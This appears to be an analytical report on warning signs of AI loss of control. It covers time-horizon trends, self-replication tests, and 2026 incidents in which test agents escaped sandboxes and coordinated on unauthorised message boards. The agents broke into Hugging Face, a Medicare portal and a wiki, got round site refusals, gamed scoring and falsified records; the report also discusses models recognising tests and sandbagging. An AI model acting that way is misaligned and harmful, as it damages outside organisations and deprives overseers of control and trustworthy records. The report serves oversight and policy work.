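METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the time horizon no longer contributed much to the conclusion. How to score cheating also depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants working software should count it as a failure, but someone worried about loss of control might count it as a success, because getting round restrictions is one of the abilities an escaping system would need. However, a test environment is usually easier to exploit than a well-defended network.

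METR has since extended its scale to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It published the update in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

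### From 12 hours to a working month

A 167-hour horizon is about 13.9 times as long as a 12-hour one, so going from 12 hours to 167 takes about 3.8 doublings. How long that takes depends on which trend the analyst extends.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| Several later estimates | 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
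| All models since 2019 | 196 days | 2 years | February 2028 |

The 89-day figure comes from the longer set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, fit the four-month trend. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch measures a rise of 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. These estimates are only a partial check on the trend, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's horizons.

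Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law and hire inspectors, and starts in February 2026. On the slowest trend, it finishes six months before models reach the working month, and on the fastest, seven months after. The starting point is just as uncertain. If the true horizon in February was 66 hours, models on the fastest trend would have reached a month in June 2026. If it was 5.3 hours, models on the slowest trend would not get there until October 2028. Even without choosing one date from this range, an official can see that preparations which take years should start now, while a costly measure that takes a week can wait for better evidence.

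These dates do not forecast loss of control. A one-month horizon is a convenient milestone for comparing trends, but nobody has shown that a model needs one to escape or that having one would be enough. A model with a 50% horizon of one month would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Loss of control requires an AI system with sufficient capability, a propensity to act against its instructions, and an opportunity to do so, such as internet access, stolen passwords or weak monitoring. A time horizon measures only capability. This resembles the old distinction between capability and intent, except that an AI system's propensities may vary with the wording of an instruction, and its developer can remove much of the opportunity by restricting what the system can access.

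Short time horizons are therefore better evidence that a system is safe than long ones are that it is dangerous. In late 2025 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond an earlier one that was unlikely to spread copies of itself outside human control. Inferring low risk from a short horizon is sound, since a system that usually fails at a day's work is unlikely to run itself for months. A long horizon rules out that inference but does not prove that the system is dangerous.

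The British government's AI Security Institute tests some of the relevant skills directly. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from its developer's servers, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running. The leading models of early 2025 could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the best success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models also completed half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. By May 2026, the newest models were ahead of the institute's earlier trend for cyber skills.

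These tests are closer to real indicators than software tasks are, because a system could hardly escape without some of the skills they measure. But a replication attempt succeeds only if every step does. If there were four independent steps and a model completed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. The tests also took place in simplified settings where nobody was trying to catch the model.

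### Models that recognise a test

Testers check whether a model tends to misbehave by giving it chances to do so. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and newer models often detect that they are being tested. METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment.

A test that finds no dangerous behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If tests that would reveal it 80% of the time find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the same result lowers the chance only to about 9%. A model that recognises capability tests might also do badly on purpose if it has learned that high scores bring restrictions, so its score would show only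 the least it can do.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models show far fewer faults, since they may have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning resembles the CIA memo that took fruitless searches in Iraq as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden, but it is more coherent because METR treats visible faults as partly good news and their absence as partly bad. A company whose models really do improve still needs a way to show it. METR thinks this requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a test before release cannot provide.

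Two of OpenAI's practices help keep some of the evidence usable. It does not train its models against their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, which gives them less incentive to disguise that reasoning. It also monitors models used inside the company, where they may have fewer clues that they are being checked. Tests can themselves give AI systems an opportunity to escape human control, since AI agents broke into outside systems during evaluations in 2026.

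### How much AI research AI already does

A time horizon cannot show whether AI is speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. This process matters for warning because it would shorten the doubling times that any projection depends on. AI companies hold most of the evidence about it.

Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, where leading means doing a piece of work from start to finish under human supervision. The company used its own models to rate the work, so part of the rise could reflect how they rated it. The share also cannot keep growing at this rate for long, since two more doublings would exceed 100%. By an older Anthropic measure, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost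 certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the share of research tasks that the company's AI agents complete. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's newest models.

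METR has tried to produce a figure independent of a company's own accounting. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low, and found the argument inadequately supported by the evidence, which included a small staff survey (METR, 2026). In September it had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). By early November four METR researchers had also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic.

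METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers can examine the test scores but have to take much of the rest on trust.

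The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores as a speed-up of only 1.4 times, because one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run that may have produced a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers that the scores were not METR's main reason. He may be right, but outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the other evidence is redacted. METR also ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the acceleration, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

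Anthropic plans to tighten security and monitoring when it reaches its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of progress in one. In August it reported a speed-up of less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, but the uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 makes that indistinguishable from two. Anthropic has since written in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models. With estimates this uncertain, the threshold is a poor trigger unless the company decides beforehand to act on the upper end of the range.

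### The case against alarm

Many critics accept that scores are rising but deny that the scores measure anything dangerous. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that the tasks are unrealistic because they can be marked automatically, involve no other agents, and seldom let mistakes have lasting consequences. Marcus rejects human working time as a measure of difficulty in *The latest AI scaling graph*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

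Naam bases the argument on company records. He calculates that models can complete real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Projections from benchmarks imply tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and he says the gap is growing.

A factor of 33 is only five doublings, so the usual reply is that exponential growth will soon close such gaps. This is true only if performance on real work grows as fast as performance on the benchmark, which OpenAI's success rates allow us to check roughly. If three and six hours are typical lengths for its two groups of tasks, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Two data points for each month are too few to test whether the curve fits, and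 researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, the figures suggest that both sides may be right, with agents quickly becoming able to do longer work some of the time but only slowly becoming dependable.

The company records cast more doubt on the claim that AI will soon run a laboratory by itself than on the claim that it could break out of one, because an employer needs more reliability than an escaping system does. A system that could try a hundred times might need only one success, although each failure would give defenders a chance to notice. Models also do best at tasks whose results are easy to check, and much of an escape would involve tasks of this kind, like finding a password that works. Witkin's points suggest that reliability would still matter, because an escaped system would face opponents and could make mistakes it could not undo.

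The most alarming forecasts go well beyond these measurements. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine describes his timetable as an outlier even among people who fear such risks. The timetable depends on a feedback loop that METR could not rule out but has not shown.

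### Signs of foreign AI programmes

American analysts can read METR's reports on American models, but no outside tester is known to have spent 11 weeks inside a Chinese laboratory. Although the law lets the intelligence community collect more freely on foreign companies than on domestic ones, it still has to study Chinese laboratories mostly from outside, as it did with Soviet uranium.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
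|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The most computing power a developer could have | Smuggled, rented and home-made chips escape the count, and most chips serve ordinary customers |
| Electricity | The size of a large data centre | A site's power does not show what its computers are doing |
| Published models | What a developer could do some months earlier | The developer may hold back its best model or train on a rival's answers |
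| Hiring and research papers | New priorities, such as automated research | Firms advertise ambitions, and secret projects recruit quietly |

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and few firms can make the best ones. Analysts can check a chip count against electricity use. An advanced chip needs roughly one to two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a site that draws 100 megawatts could run about 50,000 to 100,000 chips. Satellites can see the cooling equipment and power lines of a site that large. As with the Soviet ore, the resulting upper limit is only as accurate as the count, and a hidden supply would raise it.

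An efficient developer can also use too little computing power to be noticed by satellite. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the model's final training took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 57 days. That many chips need only a few megawatts and would fit in an ordinary data centre. The whole project required more chip-hours, because the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

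A published model is better evidence than a building because anyone can test it. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from its capabilities index that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap is about eight points. For comparison, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and GPT-5.6 Sol 162.

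The gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. If American progress doubled in speed and Chinese models still trailed by seven months, they would be about 16 points behind. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. METR saw three at Anthropic that were better than any public model, and Chinese developers may have their own. A rival could also close the gap in a day by stealing a model's weights.

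The lag could still provide warning. If an American model shows a dangerous ability, a Chinese one may have it about seven months later, which gives governments that long to agree on precautions or strengthen their defences. In 1947 analysts used the American timetable in much the same way to estimate when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and their estimate was more accurate than the ones that replaced it. The method is more useful for estimating when a capability might arrive than for judging whether it would be kept under control, because it cannot show how carefully a foreign developer tests or confines its models.

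A sudden halt in publishing can also be an indicator. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An AI laboratory that suddenly stops publishing its models might be hiding a breakthrough, but it might also have run out of money or decided to charge for its models. Analysts could separate these explanations by checking whether the laboratory has also stopped buying chips and electricity.

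## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026: who found out and when

In 2026 AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other software. Nobody had told these agents to attack outside systems. The break-ins are a test of tactical warning. In the two best-documented cases, the developer learned what its agents had done a week after one attack ended and up to eight weeks after the other.

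### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. The tests ran on computers meant to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to the company's August technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July, found login credentials that strangers had left exposed, and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied four private collections of source code. They went from one foothold to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, which left defenders very little time to respond.

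METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. On 16 July it announced that it had detected the attack earlier that week and that an autonomous AI system had run it from start to finish (reprinted in part in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company could not tell whose system it was, and SecurityBrief UK reported that it did not know which model the attacker had used. The attack began on a Saturday, and one of the fixes Hugging Face listed in its own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was getting serious alerts to a responder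 within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been slow.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity in its research network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies identified the attacker only when they compared their evidence. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor dated 20 July, named no developer. OpenAI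 (2026) admitted its role on 21 July.

### The warning signs inside OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in late May one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to agents probing the research network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

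Treated as indicators, these signs would have given about six weeks, two weeks and six days of warning, respectively, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents cooperating. They therefore treated the problem as only a security fault. In 1962, the analysts watching Berlin and those watching Cuba missed a connection in much the same way.

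This part of the account comes from OpenAI. The company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but the independent investigation by METR and Redwood barely covered these weeks. Their investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information, although METR says that, apart from the gaps it marks, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

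### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

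OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 days. It had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old test and training runs in response to the Hugging Face attack. It then waited at least 29 days before emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email came 83 days after the breach by Australian dates, or 84 days if the breach is dated 18 June, as it is in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

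The warning then moved slowly through the government. Staff opened the email on 11 September. On 15 September they confirmed the security flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact. The rating was reasonable for the data involved, but the incident was also the first known case in Australia of an AI agent breaking into a government system unprompted. OpenAI's responders had made a similar mistake on 5 July. Security teams usually rank incidents by the damage done, so an incident can get a low rating even if the way it happened is an important warning.

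At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI had earlier attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon now said it was better to inform people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had begun monitoring training in real time and had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

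### Who learned what, and when

In another OpenAI case, Reuters revealed that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site. OpenAI then admitted on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) dates the incident to the spring.

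Other developers' models also broke into outside systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, bzh.life reported that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cyber security test in May.

| Event | First detection | Developer knew its agents were responsible | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
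|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's breaches, from April | Not given | Not given | Not given | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| German wiki, spring | Not given | Not given | European Commission, by 7 September | Early September, by Reuters |
| Google's breaches, May | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, by the prime minister |
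| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | Police told by Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

"Not given" means only that these accounts leave out the date. The companies may have published it elsewhere.

The table covers only a small part of what happened. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An analyst can't calculate a base rate from either figure without knowing how many agents ran without incident, and only the developers have that number.

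### Why intelligence agencies saw so little

Intelligence agencies look for hostile governments and groups, which recruit people, buy equipment and discuss their plans. No one planned these attacks. The agents discussed the attack on Hugging Face at length, but on a server inside an American company, where the law restricts what American intelligence agencies may collect. An agency that had seen the traffic arriving at Hugging Face would probably have attributed it to criminals using AI.

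A government had a better chance of detecting the Medicare portal break-in, because it was the victim. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way round. The site's logs may have recorded those refusals. But public websites refuse automated requests all the time, so a few more would have been almost no evidence of a break-in (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

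Speed was another obstacle. An intelligence report that took a day to write and approve would have reached Hugging Face after the agents had gained administrator-level control. For attacks this fast, the most useful tactical warning is an automatic alarm at the developer or the victim. An intelligence agency can contribute more afterwards, by comparing reports from several victims to identify a shared attacker. It needs to receive those reports first, and the Australian Signals Directorate waited five days for one about an Australian government website.

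### What public sources can reveal

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked in *Signals in the Noise* whether people outside governments and AI companies could detect loss of control from public information. For the paper, written for the AI governance research organisation Arcadia Impact, they interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cyber security, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety. When it was published on 23 June, they noted that there was not yet a confirmed real incident on which to test their methods. The Medicare breach had happened four days earlier, but even OpenAI had not noticed it.

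The paper describes two kinds of threat. An agent could escape and gather resources for itself, or a legitimately deployed agent could gradually do more than its operators intended while they check its work less and less. Bollinger and colleagues prioritised the second kind because it needs no new capability. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent asked to fix a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The Hugging Face attack, which came less than three weeks after the paper was published, was closer to the first kind.

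The researchers list 12 traces that an observer might find, and rate each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. The table gives their ratings for six of these traces, and its last column shows how each trace applies to the incidents of 2026.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Likely use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with AI systems that users publish | High | High | Little, since no members of the public were using the models under test |
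| Effort or skill out of proportion to the task | High | High | Some, for a victim reading its own logs |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Little, since OpenAI's models ran on its own systems |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, but high with regulatory access | High | A great deal, for anyone with OpenAI's records |
| Reports in incident databases | High | Medium | Only after a victim or reporter had published |
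| Activity too fast or continuous for a person | Medium | Low | Little, since ordinary software behaves the same way |

Bollinger and colleagues consider the third trace the most reliable detection point now available. Powerful models need so much computing that most agents have to send each step of their reasoning to one of a few large cloud providers. Monitoring that traffic could catch an agent that had escaped onto an ordinary computer, but it would not catch one whose reasoning still ran inside its developer's own data centre.

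The researchers also claim that observers could use their three main methods without help from AI companies or intelligence services. Their ratings support this for published conversations, but much less for unexpected connections, which are hard to monitor without a regulator's powers. They acknowledge that public sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most revealing records.

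The main working example of the approach is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly and looks for scheming, deception and similar behaviour. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it has documented hundreds of incidents. An outside count could give strategic warning if, for example, a kind of deception became common soon after a new model came out. But people post what surprises them, and some may edit or invent conversations. A rise in incidents could also mean that more people had started posting. The Observatory also relies on conversations with models that the public can use, so it was poorly placed to see tests of an unreleased one.

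The German wiki may be the best argument for using public sources, because agents had left messages there that outsiders could read. An observer who knew what to look for might have found them months before Reuters published its story.

### Loss of control, faulty tests or both

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop. The attack on Hugging Face clearly met the first condition. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then noted that the goal was still a solution. It is doubtful that the attack met the second condition. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI started shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. But agents had regained internet access within three days of the repairs of 5 July, and OpenAI was still finding versions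 of the research model to shut down on 29 July. People could stop the agents once they understood what was happening, which took weeks.

The tests were also badly designed. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. Some of the 198 were impossible, and the agents seldom gave up. In July, Fortune (2026) and OpenAI described the attack as a search for the test's answers. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but it did not.

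Design faults explain why the agents had a motive and an opportunity, but not why they kept going after recognising that they had strayed from their task. OpenAI found that attempts to get round restrictions had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of them. The best reading is therefore that OpenAI had trained a model inclined to break rules, then tested it in an environment where design faults let it do so.

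The two explanations call for different warnings. If faulty tests were the main cause, other developers running similar tests most need warning, and the incidents should become rare as those tests are fixed. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, which would make ordinary use less worrying. Break-ins will continue in new settings if the models' own tendencies were the main cause, and every organisation with a website needs to know. To tell which explanation is right, an analyst can decide now to count the break-ins that occur after developers have repaired their tests. The New South Wales case is weak evidence that repairs are not enough, but OpenAI may have found it sooner because it was looking harder.

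OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and it did give strategic warning, since it showed what agents could do before one had caused a disaster. A member of the METR investigation, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, suggested that it might be the last such warning. Some evidence supports that fear. Agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. If later models falsify records well, developers will lose much of the evidence that let them reconstruct the events of July.

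### Voluntary disclosure and compulsory reporting

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident a day after realising it, then let in outside investigators. Disclosure was slower in the Medicare case, and the German case came out through the press. Investigators also depend on companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges that, while negotiating the wording of its findings, it was aware that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

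The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the German wiki but would not say when. Fortune also wrote that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but this may be too broad now that states have begun to pass AI laws. The new Super Intelligence Force is reviewing incident reporting in the United States.

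Under a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August, Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before the email but still 69 days after the break-in. Better monitoring would have saved more time than faster reporting, because a deadline starts only when the company notices the break-in. Even a two-day deadline would have left a gap of 56 days.

A reporting deadline would have helped Hugging Face only if it had covered incidents inside OpenAI. A report due two days after the discovery on 5 July would have arrived by 7 July, four days before the attack. With a 15-day deadline, it could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended. But a rule that covers internal incidents also produces many reports that lead nowhere. In an invented example, agents break the rules of a test 2,000 times a year, and 20 of these cases lead to an outside break-in. If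 a regulator received a report of every case, each would have a 1% chance of leading to a break-in. If it required reports only when agents took administrator control, it might get 100, of which 15 would lead to a break-in. A 15% chance is enough to justify pausing a test and telephoning the sites the agents had visited.

Australia is considering a rule of this broader kind. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, without publishing the review's findings. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that there is no rule or starting date yet, although Reuters' *Australia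 to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents compulsory reporting as settled. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome such a rule.

OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its old records for incidents. If each incident found led to a fine, other companies would have a reason not to search. The Australian government expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It could also require companies to monitor their agents, so that they would not benefit from failing to search.

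Officials can also have reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. A short delay can be sensible while engineers fix the flaw. But if a report stays with one regulator, the next likely target and other developers running similar tests can't learn from it. The first warning in Australia went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, so any reporting rule needs to name an office that reads reports at night and at weekends and knows whom to call.

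## United States offices for long-range threat analysis, from 1973 to 2026

For decades, a few small American offices were assigned to look beyond the next crisis. In 2025, the government ordered the two best known, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and ODNI's Strategic Futures Group, to close. Since then, Congress and President Trump have set up two temporary bodies to study advanced AI, and both must report in early 2027.

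### The Office of Net Assessment

Net assessment is a long-range comparison of rival countries' military strengths, weaknesses and trends. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the Office of Net Assessment, defends it in CNAS (2025). He traces the office to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger. They wanted the secretary to have an independent view of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including who was ahead, how that was changing, and what problems and opportunities were coming. Andrew Marshall, the first director, stayed until 2015.

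Intelligence agencies mainly study foreign forces, while net assessment compares those forces with American ones. For example, intelligence analysts might count Soviet tanks in Central Europe, and net assessment analysts would judge whether those tanks could still win a war there in 20 years. *Office of Net Assessment*, an online encyclopedia article, says the office looked 20 to 30 years ahead and often paid outside contractors to help.

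The Office of Net Assessment employed about a dozen civilians and officers and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to a newspaper report quoted in Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*. That was less than 0.003% of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that reassigned the whole staff and cancelled the office's contracts, as Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reported the same day.

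Accounts conflict on whether the closure lasted. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, quotes the Pentagon's spokesman promising to rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". The encyclopedia article reports that the Pentagon later restored it with a smaller budget. A reduced office therefore probably exists again, but confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on a promise and one secondary account.

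Much of the office's work is secret, so it is hard to say how much the government lost by closing it. The New York Times (2025) cites the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who wrote that some of the studies became famous while others went to only one or two readers. It also reports that the office took on risky research that others in the Pentagon avoided, sometimes without tangible or immediate results. The Pentagon said it wanted to focus on the most pressing challenges. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, questioned closing an office that prepared for long-term competition as China grew stronger. Both sides have a point, and it is too early to judge between them by a forecast made in 2015 about 2040.

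The office's mandate also fitted some threats better than others. Net assessment compares rival countries, so it is a natural way to study the American and Chinese militaries' use of AI but is poorly suited to a lone attacker with a pathogen or an AI agent that leaves its test environment.

### What ODNI closed in August 2025

On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. ODNI promised to cut its size by over 40% and save more than $700 million a year (ODNI, 2025), though its *Fact Sheet* on the same plan puts the cut at nearly 50%. The table lists the decisions that most affected long-range and biological warning.

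| Body | Its work | Decision | ODNI's reason | Stated yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Futures Group | Long-range forecasts, mainly a *Global Trends* report every four years | Abolish | Partisanship and poor tradecraft | None given |
| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Move its core functions to other parts of ODNI, including the NIC | Redundancy, and health is outside ODNI's core mission | About $29 million |
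| National Intelligence University | Teaching intelligence staff | Move its programmes to the National Defense University | Too narrow for a separate university | About $40 million |
| IARPA | Funding research for the IC | Keep, but turn to near-term problems | Long-term ideas may prove irrelevant | None given |

The fact sheet also gives savings of $10 million for a centre on cyber threats and $7 million for one on foreign influence. Together the four savings come to $86 million, about 12% of the $700 million. Most of the savings were to come from elsewhere, so the budget target alone doesn't explain why ODNI chose these bodies.

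### Redundancy and the state of the National Intelligence Council

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence argued that the biosecurity centre duplicated work the National Intelligence Council already did. Duplication is a real problem, because when two offices write papers from the same reports, an official may take the second paper as confirmation of the first. But the council can replace the centre only if it has enough staff.

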